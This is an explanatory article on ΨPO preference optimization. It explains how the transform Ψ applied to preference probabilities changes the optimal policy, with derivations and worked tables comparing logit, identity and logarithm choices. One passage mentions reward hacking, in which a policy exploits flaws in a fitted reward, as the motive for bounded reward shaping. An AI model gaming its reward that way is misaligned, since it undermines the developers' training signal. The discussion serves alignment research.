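# The choice of Ψ in ΨPO: how transforming preference probabilities changes what preference optimization learns

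## The ΨPO objective and its solution

ΨPO (Ψ-preference optimization) is a family of objectives for training a language model on human comparisons, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Each objective applies a function Ψ to the probability that people prefer one response to another, then averages the result over pairs of responses. Ψ can be any nondecreasing function. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), first posted in October 2023, introduced the family.

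### Preferences, opponents and the reference policy

Take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and three possible responses. A is a correct explanation in plain words. B is also correct but full of equations. C is the old, mistaken explanation that the sky reflects the sea.

The preference probability p(y ≻ y') is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers response y to response y' for the given prompt. By definition, p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1 and p(y ≻ y) = 1/2. Suppose that p(A ≻ B) = 0.6, which means that 60% of the rater population would pick A over B. Suppose also that p(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and p(A ≻ C) = 0.778. Each label in a dataset records which of two responses one rater picked on one occasion, so we don't observe these probabilities directly.

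A policy π gives a distribution over responses for each prompt, and a language model is treated here as a policy. Two other distributions stay fixed during training. The reference policy π_ref is the model that training starts from, typically one that developers have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. In the example, it produces A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%. The comparison distribution μ generates the response y' that a policy's response is compared against. In the example, it produces each of the three responses with probability 1/3. In practice μ and π_ref are often the same model, because developers sample both responses from the starting model and send them to raters. But they can differ, since many developers reuse comparison data generated by somebody else's model, and they have different roles in the mathematics.

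Training also needs a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π_ref. A policy that always answered with A would have a divergence of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, while one that always answered with B would have a divergence of only log(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69. The regularization strength τ, a positive number, sets how much the objective falls per unit of divergence, so a larger τ keeps the trained model closer to π_ref.

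### Bradley–Terry, RLHF and DPO

Before ΨPO, most work on learning from comparisons went through a reward, a single number r(y) for the quality of each response. The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to preferences by assuming

p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)). This requires more than a consistent ranking. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the log-odds are 0.405 and 0.847. Reward gaps add, so A must beat C with log-odds 1.253, a probability of about 0.778. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) use these numbers to make the same point in *Preference learning made easy*, and the example above borrows them so that Bradley–Terry holds exactly. If p(A ≻ C) were 0.9 instead, the ranking A, B, C would still be consistent, but no rewards could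 reproduce all three probabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the model in two stages. The first fits a reward to the data by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l the other one. The second trains the policy to maximize

E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of responses for which the fitted reward is accurate, and it preserves variety in the policy's responses, which might otherwise collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

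Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the reward in the first-stage loss with τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so it fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the policy that minimizes this loss is the one that the two stages of RLHF would reach.

### From rewards to a function of preferences

Azar and colleagues saw two assumptions in RLHF. One is that a reward per response can stand in for preferences between pairs. The other is that a reward model fitted to the collected comparisons stays accurate on the new responses that the policy produces as it trains. DPO does without the second, having no reward model, but still leans on the first. To examine both, they wanted RLHF and DPO stated in terms of preferences alone, with no reward anywhere in the formula. So they kept the shape of RLHF's second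 stage and put a function of the preference probability where the reward had been:

maximize over π: E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y' | x))] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the prompt x comes from the training prompts, y from π, and y' from μ. The KL term is now an average over prompts too.

The two most important choices of Ψ are the logit and the identity. The logit, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), recovers RLHF and DPO when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The identity, Ψ(q) = q, makes the first term the probability that the policy's response is preferred to one drawn from μ, and the paper derives identity preference optimization (IPO) from this choice. Many other choices are valid, including the logarithm and a step function that is 0 below one half and 1 above it. With the step function, a response scores 1 against every opponent that a majority ranks below it, however slim the majority.

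Zhang and Ranganath give an argument for applying the function to each pair's preference probability rather than to the overall average. They impose two conditions on a measure of model quality based only on preference data. With one prompt, one response and one opponent, the measure must rise with the preference probability. And if someone mixes two sets of prompts, two models or two opponents, the mixture's score must be the average of the two separate scores, weighted by the mixing proportions. They prove that the only measures satisfying both conditions are averages of h(p(y ≻ y')) for some strictly increasing h. This is the first term of ΨPO, except that Azar and colleagues also allow Ψ to be flat in places. The second condition is open to dispute, since a developer who cares about the worst prompt more than the average one would reject it. The theorem also holds for any strictly increasing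 h, so it doesn't settle which one to use.

The objective contains the true preference probabilities, which are unknown. It is best read as defining a target, and how to reach that target from single labels is a separate problem.

In the original sense of ΨPO, Ψ takes a probability and the policy maximizes the average of Ψ. Some later work uses the name differently. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) presents Ψ as a convex loss applied to the log-ratio gap, which is how much more the policy favours the winner over the loser than π_ref does. Its Ψ is −log σ(z) for DPO and (z − 1)² for IPO. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sets out this same family with the letter f.

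### Deriving the optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution, which can be derived without calculus. If π can be any distribution for each prompt, the objective is an average of separate problems, one per prompt, so we can solve it for a single fixed prompt and omit the prompt from the notation.

First, average over the opponent. Define the score of a response as

g(y) = E_{y'∼μ}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))].

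The score does not depend on π, so the objective becomes Σ_y π(y)·g(y) − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref). This is the RLHF objective with g in place of the reward.

Next, divide by τ and write out the divergence. Since g(y)/τ is the logarithm of exp(g(y)/τ), both terms fit under one logarithm:

Σ_y π(y)·log[ π_ref(y)·exp(g(y)/τ) / π(y) ].

The numerator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(g(y)/τ) be its sum, and define

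π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(g(y)/τ) / Z.

Replace the numerator by Z·π*(y) and pull log Z out of the sum. What remains is

log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second part depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the unique maximizer is π = π*, where **π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(g(y)/τ)**.

The argument holds for any g that gives every response a finite score, wherever g comes from. The logit violates this condition when some preference is exactly 0 or 1. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) states the result for any signal, including rewards and win rates, and calls the solution classical. Multiplying the last line of the derivation by τ also shows that the objective at any other policy π is exactly τ·KL(π ‖ π*) below its maximum.

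With the logit, the scores of A, B and C in the example are 0.553, 0.147 and −0.700. At τ = 1 the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by 1.74, 1.16 and 0.50, and after normalization the policy gives A 32.3%, B 53.8% and C 13.8%. B is still the most common answer, although a majority prefers A to it, because π_ref gives B much more weight. A becomes more likely than B only when τ is below about 0.44. As τ goes to zero, all the weight moves to the response with the highest score, and as τ grows without limit, the policy approaches π_ref. A response that π_ref never produces keeps probability zero whatever its score.

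The formula separates the two fixed distributions neatly. π_ref enters as a multiplier, and μ enters through the scores and nowhere else. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, rely on this separation to study the effect of μ alone for the identity. (Their β is 1/τ, while Rafailov and colleagues write β for τ itself.)

### Only differences in score matter

Computing Z means summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for a language model. Comparing two responses removes it. Take the ratio π*(y)/π*(y'), then logarithms:

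log(π*(y)/π*(y')) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')) = (g(y) − g(y'))/τ.

The left side is the log-ratio gap of the optimal policy. The right side depends on Ψ only through the difference between two scores. In the example, the logit scores of A and B differ by 0.405, so at τ = 1 the odds of A against B rise by a factor of e^0.405 = 1.5, from 20:50 to 30:50. With the identity, the scores are 0.626 and 0.533, so the odds rise by a factor of only 1.10.

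Adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because Z cancels it. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

If we replace Ψ by aΨ + b with a positive, every score g(y) becomes a·g(y) + b. The constant b cancels, and the right-hand side becomes a·(g(y) − g(y'))/τ, the same expression we get by dividing τ by a and leaving Ψ unchanged. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states this more generally for rewards, noting that scaling the reward and the KL coefficient by the same positive factor preserves the optimal policy.

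Ψ thus has no natural unit. The identity Ψ(q) = q at τ = 1/2 has the same solution as the margin Ψ(q) = 2q − 1, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, at τ = 1. Someone who recorded preferences in percent would have to multiply τ by 100 to get the same policy. Two transformations differ in a way that adjusting τ cannot undo only if they differ in shape, meaning how the slope at one preference probability compares with the slope at another.

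### The factor of 4 between logit and identity

Comparing two transformations at the same τ is therefore not a fair comparison. The logit has slope 1/(q(1 − q)), which equals 4 at q = 1/2, while the identity has slope 1. Close to even preferences, the logit is nearly the straight line 4q − 2. By the rescaling rule with a = 4 and b = −2, the identity with τ/4 gives nearly the same solution as the logit with τ when all preferences are close to even.

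How close is close? At q = 0.6 the logit is 0.405 and the line gives 0.4. At 0.7 the values are 0.847 and 0.8, and at 0.778 they are 1.253 and 1.111. By 0.99 the logit has reached 4.60 and the line only 1.96. The preferences in the example are moderate, so the conversion should work tolerably well there, and it does:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy π_ref | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
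| Logit, τ = 1 | 32.3% | 53.8% | 13.8% |
| Identity, τ = 1 | 22.7% | 51.7% | 25.6% |
| Identity, τ = 1/4 | 31.2% | 53.8% | 15.0% |

Most of the difference between the second and third rows, where the identity appears to hardly move the model, comes from the different units of the two choices of Ψ. The small difference that remains between the second and fourth rows comes from the shape of Ψ. The logit gives extra credit for the more lopsided comparisons with C, and no choice of τ for the identity can reproduce that effect exactly.

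Tang and colleagues derive the same factor another way, without assuming that preferences are close to even. They expand the training losses around the point where the policy still equals π_ref. Write ρ for the log-ratio gap between the preferred and the other response. To second order, a smooth convex loss f(τρ) behaves like the squared loss (cρ − 1)² with c = τ·f''(0)/|f'(0)|. For DPO's logistic loss, f'(0) = −1/2 and f''(0) = 1/4, so c = τ/2. The IPO loss pulls ρ towards 1/(2τ), which corresponds to c = 2τ. Equating the two values of c shows that IPO needs a quarter of DPO's τ to behave like DPO at the start of training.

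The mismatch also appeared in training experiments. On a summarization task with a larger model as judge, the squared loss did best with its coefficient near 1, while most of the other losses did best near 10. This difference is in the predicted direction, but for the logistic loss the expansion gives only a factor of 2 in those units, and the expansion holds only while the policy is near π_ref. With the coefficient tuned for each loss, peak win rates were similar.

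## What each transformation does when Bradley–Terry holds

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each preference probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so we can work out how the shape of Ψ affects what is learned. The logit recovers the reward behind the preferences, and any other Ψ gives a transformed version of that reward.

### The logit gives back the reward

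RLHF, DPO and ΨPO with Ψ set to the logit all have the same optimal policy if Bradley–Terry holds for some reward r (Azar et al., Proposition 1).

To prove it, start with a single pair and write z for r(y) − r(y'). Since σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and 1 − σ(z) = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)), their ratio is e^z. The logarithm of that ratio is z again, so

Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) = r(y) − r(y').

Next, average over opponents drawn from μ:

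g(y) = r(y) − E_{y'∼μ}[r(y')].

The last term is the opponents' average reward, which is the same for every response y. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the optimal policy, so we can drop this term. This leaves the RLHF objective with reward r, so the two objectives have the same optimum π*. In the blue-sky example, rewards of 1.253, 0.847 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce the three preference probabilities. The rewards average 0.700 under μ, and subtracting this average gives the logit scores of 0.553, 0.147 and −0.700.

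That leaves DPO. Suppose a share p of raters prefers y to y'. Averaged over raters, the DPO loss on this pair is

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q), where q = σ(τ · log-ratio gap).

The derivative of the loss with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), so the loss is lowest at q = p. The policy π* has a log-ratio gap of (r(y) − r(y'))/τ, which gives q = σ(r(y) − r(y')) = p. So π* minimizes the loss on every pair, and therefore on average. Rafailov and colleagues reach the same result by rearranging the formula for π* to give the reward, r(y) = τ·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ·log Z, and substituting it into Bradley–Terry, where log Z cancels.

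The one-pair step also shows that comparing each response y with one fixed response y' is enough to recover every reward up to a constant, since r(y) = r(y') + log(p/(1 − p)) with p = p(y ≻ y'). *PITA* (2025) describes a method for steering a model while it generates text, and uses this identity to write the value of a partial response in terms of preferences over one reference completion.

### What the proof assumes

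Bradley–Terry must hold exactly with finite rewards, so no preference probability can be 0 or 1. The proof uses the true preference probabilities rather than a finite sample of labels, and it assumes the RLHF reward is the r that generates those probabilities, up to a constant per prompt. It also lets π be any distribution, which a real network can only approximate. All three methods must use the same π_ref and τ.

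DPO also needs comparisons that cover the responses π_ref can produce. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses that are equally likely under π_ref and a μ that produces only two of them. The data determine the ratio between the probabilities of the two sampled responses but do not determine the third's probability, so infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss. DPO has the same problem, because both losses depend only on log-ratio gaps between sampled pairs. The ΨPO objective still has a unique solution, since it compares the third response with responses sampled from μ.

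The proof does not need μ to equal π_ref. In fact μ drops out of the optimum altogether, because it affects only the constant. This is special to the logit. With the identity, the optimum that Chen and colleagues derive still depends on μ. (Without Bradley–Terry, DPO and RLHF still agree with each other whenever a Bradley–Terry fit exists, but ΨPO with the logit need not agree with them.)

The proof also doesn't require a good reference policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective only if the RLHF optimum makes the preferred response in every pair the more likely one. This condition fails in the blue-sky example at τ = 1, where the RLHF optimum leaves B more likely than A. But the DPO loss on that pair is still lowest at the RLHF optimum, because the log-ratio gap between A and B there is 0.405, and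 σ(0.405) = 0.6, the share of raters who prefer A.

Yang and colleagues do establish that the methods can agree and still rank responses badly, with both putting the less popular response first. They acknowledge that for RLHF this is the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. They also argue that DPO's gradients fade before the ranking flips, but that concerns how training reaches the optimum and doesn't change where the optimum is.

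### Other transformations reshape the reward

For any other Ψ, substituting Bradley–Terry into the score gives

g(y) = E_{y'∼μ}[Ψ(σ(r(y) − r(y')))].

The composite function Ψ(σ(·)) maps a reward gap to a score. When Ψ is the logit, the score is the gap itself. When Ψ is the identity, the score is the logistic function σ of the gap, and when Ψ(q) = log q, the score is log σ of the gap.

It is easiest to see what this does with a single fixed opponent. Let the opponent have reward 0, and take four responses with rewards −4, 0, 2 and 4:

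| Reward of the response | Logit score | Identity score | Logarithm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | 0.018 | −4.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 | −0.02 |

The identity column is also the probability of beating the opponent, and it saturates at both ends. Going from reward 0 to 2 adds 0.381 to the score, but going from 2 to 4 adds only 0.101, and a response with reward −8 would score barely less than the one at −4. The logarithm saturates only for good responses. When a response's reward is far below the opponent's, log σ(z) is almost equal to z, so the score gaps between bad responses are nearly as large as their reward gaps. When the reward is far above the opponent's, log q is close to q − 1, so the logarithm behaves like the identity shifted down by 1.

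With one opponent, every nondecreasing reshaping s of the reward gap corresponds to a choice of Ψ, namely Ψ(q) = s(log(q/(1 − q))). For example, cutting off reward gaps at ±3 corresponds to a Ψ that equals the logit for preference probabilities between about 0.047 and 0.953 and is constant outside that range. So under Bradley–Terry, choosing Ψ is the same problem as reward shaping in RLHF, and two proposals from the reward-shaping literature correspond to setting Ψ to the identity and the logarithm.

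*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the identity under the name Preference as Reward. The method replaces the fitted reward with the average of σ(r(y) − r(y')) over a few reference responses y'. This average estimates the identity score, with a reward model in place of the raters. The method is meant to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the fitted reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues want a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off, because they consider the high-reward region the most prone to hacking. Training usually starts from the reference model, so reward gaps begin near zero, where the logistic curve is steepest. The flat lower end of the curve matters less under this reasoning, since the policy shouldn't spend much time there.

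Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive the logarithm from a definition of the goal in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They count a response as good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the trained model to sample from π_ref conditional on the response being good. By Bayes' rule, this target distribution is proportional to π_ref(y)·p(good | y). At τ = 1, the KL-regularized optimum matches the target if g(y) = log p(good | y), which under Bradley–Terry is log σ(r(y) − r(reference)). Other values of τ raise p(good | y) to the power 1/τ. In the table, the logarithm at τ = 1 multiplies the probabilities under π_ref by 0.018, 0.5, 0.881 and 0.982 before normalization.

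This formula must subtract the reference reward because comparisons determine Bradley–Terry rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. A nonlinear function applied to the raw reward would give different results for different constants. ΨPO avoids this problem because it applies Ψ to a preference probability, in which the constant has already cancelled.

The logarithm also differs from the logit when a developer adds up scores for several qualities. Suppose one response beats its reference with probability 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Adding logits gives the two responses the same score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which at τ = 1 favours the more balanced first response by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. Wang and colleagues interpret the product as the probability that a response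 is good in both respects, which requires the two judgements to be independent given the prompt and response.

### Without a KL penalty, the optimum is the same

Under all these reshapings, a response with a higher reward has a higher score. If Ψ is strictly increasing, then Ψ(σ(r(y) − r(y'))) strictly increases with r(y) for every opponent y', and so does the score, which is its average over opponents.

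Proposition 4.1 of Zhang and Ranganath follows from this. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds with finite rewards, and remove the KL penalty. The objective is then the average score of the policy's responses, so an optimal policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest score. These are also the responses with the highest reward, for any strictly increasing Ψ and any comparison distribution. In the example, the logit, the identity and the logarithm all give probability 1 to the response with reward 4.

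This result requires Ψ to be strictly increasing. The step function gives the responses with rewards 2 and 4 the same score of 1, so any mixture of the two is optimal.

The proposition also assumes that the model can represent the optimal policies. Without this assumption, Ψ can matter even when there is no penalty. Suppose a network can either always give the response with reward 2, or give the response with reward 4 in 60% of cases and the one with reward 0 in the other 40%. Under the logit, the mixture has the higher average score, 2.4 against 2. Under the identity, the steady option scores higher, 0.881 against 0.789, and it also scores higher under the logarithm. A real model may face similar choices between prompts, where it can improve on one only by getting worse on another.

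### Why the regularized optima still differ

With a KL penalty, the optimum depends on the order of the scores and the size of the gaps between them, and reshaping changes those gaps.

Let π_ref give each of the four responses a probability of 25%. As before, τ = 1 for the logit goes with τ = 1/4 for the identity. The logarithm has slope 2 at even preferences, so it gets τ = 1/2:

| Policy | Reward −4 | Reward 0 | Reward 2 | Reward 4 |
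|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, τ = 1 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Identity, τ = 1/4 | 1.2% | 7.9% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Logarithm, τ = 1/2 | 0.02% | 12.6% | 39.0% | 48.4% |

All three policies rank the responses in the same order, but only the logit policy concentrates on the best one. It makes the response with reward 4 about 7.4 times as likely as the one with reward 2, compared with 1.5 times for the identity and 1.24 times for the logarithm. The logarithm lowers the probability of the worst response about as much as the logit does, while the identity leaves it at 1.2%.

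No other τ would remove the difference, because the relative sizes of the steps between scores depend on the transformation. With the logit, the score increases as much when the reward rises from 2 to 4 as when it rises from 0 to 2. With the identity, the second increase is 0.27 times as large as the first, and with the logarithm it is 0.19 times as large.

As τ goes to zero, all three policies converge on the response with reward 4, in line with Proposition 4.1, but at very different rates. Favoring that response over the one with reward 2 by 99 to 1 requires τ ≈ 0.44 with the logit, about 0.024 with the logarithm and about 0.022 with the identity. At the two smaller values, the penalty also restrains other changes to the policy much less.

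Wang and colleagues regard the logit's behaviour near probability 1 as a defect. In their example, two responses beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. At τ = 1, the logit raises the second relative to the first by a factor of 10, while the logarithm raises it by a factor of only 1.01. They argue that a person would see little difference between the two if the reference is already good, and that a fitted reward is unlikely to distinguish them reliably.

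The argument about fitted rewards is the stronger of the two. If Bradley–Terry holds, the reward gap between these responses is about 2.3, so 91% of raters would prefer the second in a direct comparison. Likewise, 88% would prefer the response with reward 4 in the table to the one with reward 2. The identity and the logarithm give the two responses in each pair similar scores because both nearly always beat a weak opponent, but that is little evidence of how raters would choose between them.

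A stronger opponent widens the gap between the identity scores again. If the fixed opponent has reward 4 instead of 0, the responses with rewards 2 and 4 get identity scores of 0.119 and 0.5. At τ = 1/4, the better response is now favoured by a factor of 4.6 instead of 1.5, while the logit's factor stays at 7.4. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the reference as a setting to tune. For helpfulness, they place it at the 85th percentile of rewards among responses sampled from the starting model, which is high enough that the logarithm still separates most of those responses.

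## How the slope of Ψ weights strong and weak preferences

Suppose a response beats some opponent with probability q, and a slightly better version would win with probability q + δ. The improvement adds about Ψ'(q)·δ to the score against that opponent, where Ψ'(q) is the slope of Ψ at q. The slope is therefore the score gained per unit of added win probability, whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. Zhang and Ranganath describe the choice of function as stretching the probability scale in some regions and contracting it in others.

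### Credit for a small gain

| Transformation | Slope at q | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 | q = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1/(q(1 − q)) | 4 | 11.1 | 101 | 1001 |
| Arcsine, 2·arcsin(√q) | 1/√(q(1 − q)) | 2 | 3.3 | 10.1 | 31.6 |
| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithm | 1/q | 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.001 |

Ψ has no natural unit, so slopes can be compared only within the same choice of Ψ. Under the logit, a tiny increase in preference probability at 0.999 raises Ψ about 250 times as much as an equal increase at 0.5. The ratio is about 16 under the arcsine and one half under the logarithm.

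The same pattern appears with larger gains. When a response goes from winning 50% of comparisons to winning 60%, its logit rises by 0.41. When it goes from 99% to 99.9%, its logit rises by 2.31. The first change adds 100 wins per thousand comparisons and the second adds nine, yet the second increase in the logit is 5.7 times the first. With the identity, the second increase is 0.09 times the first, and with the logarithm it is 0.05 times. A rise from 99% to 99.33% increases the logit as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. Azar and colleagues point to this equivalence between small gains near certainty and much larger ones near 50% as a possible defect.

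The logit gives a large weight to going from 99% to 99.9%, which may be reasonable if each loss is a serious failure, because the change removes nine losses out of ten. But a preference probability measures how many raters prefer a response, not how much they care. If 99% of raters choose one answer over another because the other has a typo, the logit still gives that comparison a very large value.

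The slopes of the logit and the logarithm, like the rewards in the previous section, differ mainly for responses that almost always win. At q = 0.01 the slopes are nearly equal, at 101 and 100. Wang and colleagues saw the effect of the different slopes when they compared a policy trained on the raw reward with one trained on its log-sigmoid transform, at roughly equal KL divergence from the starting model. The transformed reward led to fewer responses with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones.

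The arcsine row comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt, rewards the correct ones, and divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that this procedure maximizes an increasing function of the probability p of a correct answer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the function as the arcsine, whose slope puts extra weight on the easiest and hardest prompts. Without the division, every prompt has a weight of 1. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) treats the growing weight on nearly solved prompts as a fault. It replaces it with a weight that can be adjusted from a constant (the slope of the identity) to 1/p (the slope of the logarithm) and stays finite as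 p approaches 1.

The analogy with ΨPO is limited because these methods transform the policy's overall success rate on a prompt, so the weight on a prompt changes as the policy improves. ΨPO transforms the probability that one response is preferred to another before any averaging, and the resulting scores stay fixed throughout training. If ΨPO's first term used right-or-wrong marks instead of preference probabilities, Ψ would take only two values, and changing its shape would be equivalent to changing τ.

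### Two responses at matched strength

The smallest case that shows the effect on a policy has two responses, y1 and y2, with probability 1/2 each under both μ and π_ref. Let q = p(y1 ≻ y2). Each response meets itself half the time and the other one half the time, so

g(y1) = ½Ψ(½) + ½Ψ(q) and g(y2) = ½Ψ(½) + ½Ψ(1 − q).

The difference is ½[Ψ(q) − Ψ(1 − q)]. For the logit this equals log(q/(1 − q)), and since the two responses start out equally likely, the optimal policy is

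π*(y1) = σ(logit(q)/τ).

At τ = 1, the logistic function undoes the logit, so π*(y1) = q and the policy produces y1 exactly as often as raters choose it. When Ψ is the identity, the difference is q − ½, so π*(y1) = σ((q − ½)/τ).

The table compares the logit with the identity at two strengths, the matched value τ = 1/4 from before and τ ≈ 0.107, which makes the two policies agree at q = 0.99.

| Preference for y1 | Logit, τ = 1 | Identity, τ = 1/4 | Identity, τ ≈ 0.107 |
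|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

At matched strength, the two policies are almost the same up to about q = 0.75 and then diverge. For a preference of 0.99, the logit makes y1 99 times as likely as y2, while the identity makes it only about 7 times as likely. A developer can lower τ to strengthen the identity's response to near-unanimous preferences, but this also amplifies weak ones. In the last column, a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 72–28 split in the policy. At any τ, the identity moves the policy's log-odds 4.9 times as far for a preference of 0.99 as for one of 0.6, compared with 11.3 times for the logit.

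The logit gives a 60–40 split little weight relative to a 99–1 split, which suits a dataset where lopsided votes mark real errors and close votes mark matters of taste. The identity weights the two splits more evenly, so it suits a dataset where lopsided votes are often about trivia.

With two responses, the logarithm's score difference is ½[log q − log(1 − q)], half of the logit's, so at τ = 1/2 it gives exactly the same policy as the logit at τ = 1. This holds even though the slope table shows that the logarithm is almost flat in absolute terms near q = 1 compared with the logit, because every win for y1 is a loss for y2. When q rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the logarithm adds almost nothing to the score of y1 but greatly lowers the score of y2, because y2's win probability drops from 0.01 to 0.001. The slope at 1 − q therefore matters as much as the slope at q. The logarithm gives little extra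 score for further wins only when two good responses compete and both beat a third, weaker response, as in the earlier table of four rewards.

### What kind of average over opponents

A response is usually compared with many others, and ΨPO applies Ψ to each preference probability before averaging. The choice of Ψ therefore determines what kind of average is taken.

Response A beats each of two equally likely opponents with probability 0.7. Response B beats one of them with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.45. The threshold in the last row is the step function that jumps at one half.

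| Transformation | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score | Steady win probability that would score the same as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.70 | 0.72 | B | 0.72 |
| Logit | 0.85 | 2.20 | B | 0.90 |
| Logarithm | −0.357 | −0.404 | A | 0.667 |
| Threshold | 1 | 0.5 | A | none |

The last column converts each score back into a probability. For B, the identity gives the arithmetic mean of its two win probabilities, 0.99 and 0.45. The logarithm gives their geometric mean, which is lower and falls below A's 0.7. The logit gives the geometric mean of the odds. B's odds of beating the first opponent are 99 to 1 and its odds of beating the second are 9 to 11. The geometric mean is 9 to 1, so B scores the same as a response that beats each opponent 90% of the time.

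These averages differ in how often a response can lose and still score well. If B's win probability stays at 0.99 against the first opponent and falls against the second, B ties with A when the second probability reaches 0.41 under the identity, 0.495 under the logarithm, and 0.052 under the logit. Under the logit, B could therefore lose to the second opponent 94% of the time and still outscore A, which beats both opponents comfortably.

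With the threshold, B must instead win a majority against the second opponent, and even then it only ties with A. Moving from 49% to 51% against one opponent earns full credit and moving from 51% to 99% earns none, so landslide wins count no more than narrow ones. The score is also fragile when the vote is close, since a handful of raters can decide which side of 50% a preference falls on.

Curvature explains the first three rows. The logarithm's slope falls throughout, so of two responses with the same average win probability, the one with more even results always scores higher. The logit's slope falls up to one half and rises after it, so uneven results raise the score of a response that usually wins and lower the score of one that usually loses. For example, under the logit, win probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 give a score of 1.10, compared with 0.85 for a steady 0.7, while 0.1 and 0.5 give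 −1.10, compared with −0.85 for a steady 0.3.

If A and B are equally likely under π_ref, then at the matched strengths from before, the trained policy makes B 3.9 times as likely as A with the logit (τ = 1) and 1.08 times as likely with the identity (τ = 1/4). With the logarithm (τ = 1/2), A is 1.10 times as likely as B. In this example, switching from the identity to the logarithm reverses the order but hardly moves the policy, while switching to the logit keeps the order and moves the policy much further. The order cannot depend on the transform in this way when Bradley–Terry holds. It fails here because A's results imply that the two opponents are equally good, and B's results imply that they are not.

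The curve of Ψ determines both how uneven results across opponents are treated and how much credit a gain earns at different starting levels. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) separates the two. It keeps the preference probabilities as they are and replaces the plain average over opponents with a convex risk measure, a tool from finance that gives bad outcomes extra weight. One such measure averages only over the worst fraction of opponents. When that fraction is half, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.45. If a response improves by two percentage points against every opponent, its score under these measures rises by exactly 0.02, wherever it started, which is not true of any curved Ψ.

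Horwitz and colleagues also point out that the preference probability averages over raters before Ψ is applied. A response that one group loves and another hates can therefore have the same probability as one that everybody mildly likes, and no choice of Ψ can recover the difference. To account for this difference, their framework allows a second risk measure across groups of raters, which requires knowing who gave each label.

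### Best-of-N sampling and the logarithm

Best-of-N sampling improves a model's answers without training it. It draws N responses from π_ref, ranks them with a reward model and returns the top one. Although the procedure doesn't use Ψ, the resulting distribution has the same form as a KL-regularized optimum with a logarithm as the score.

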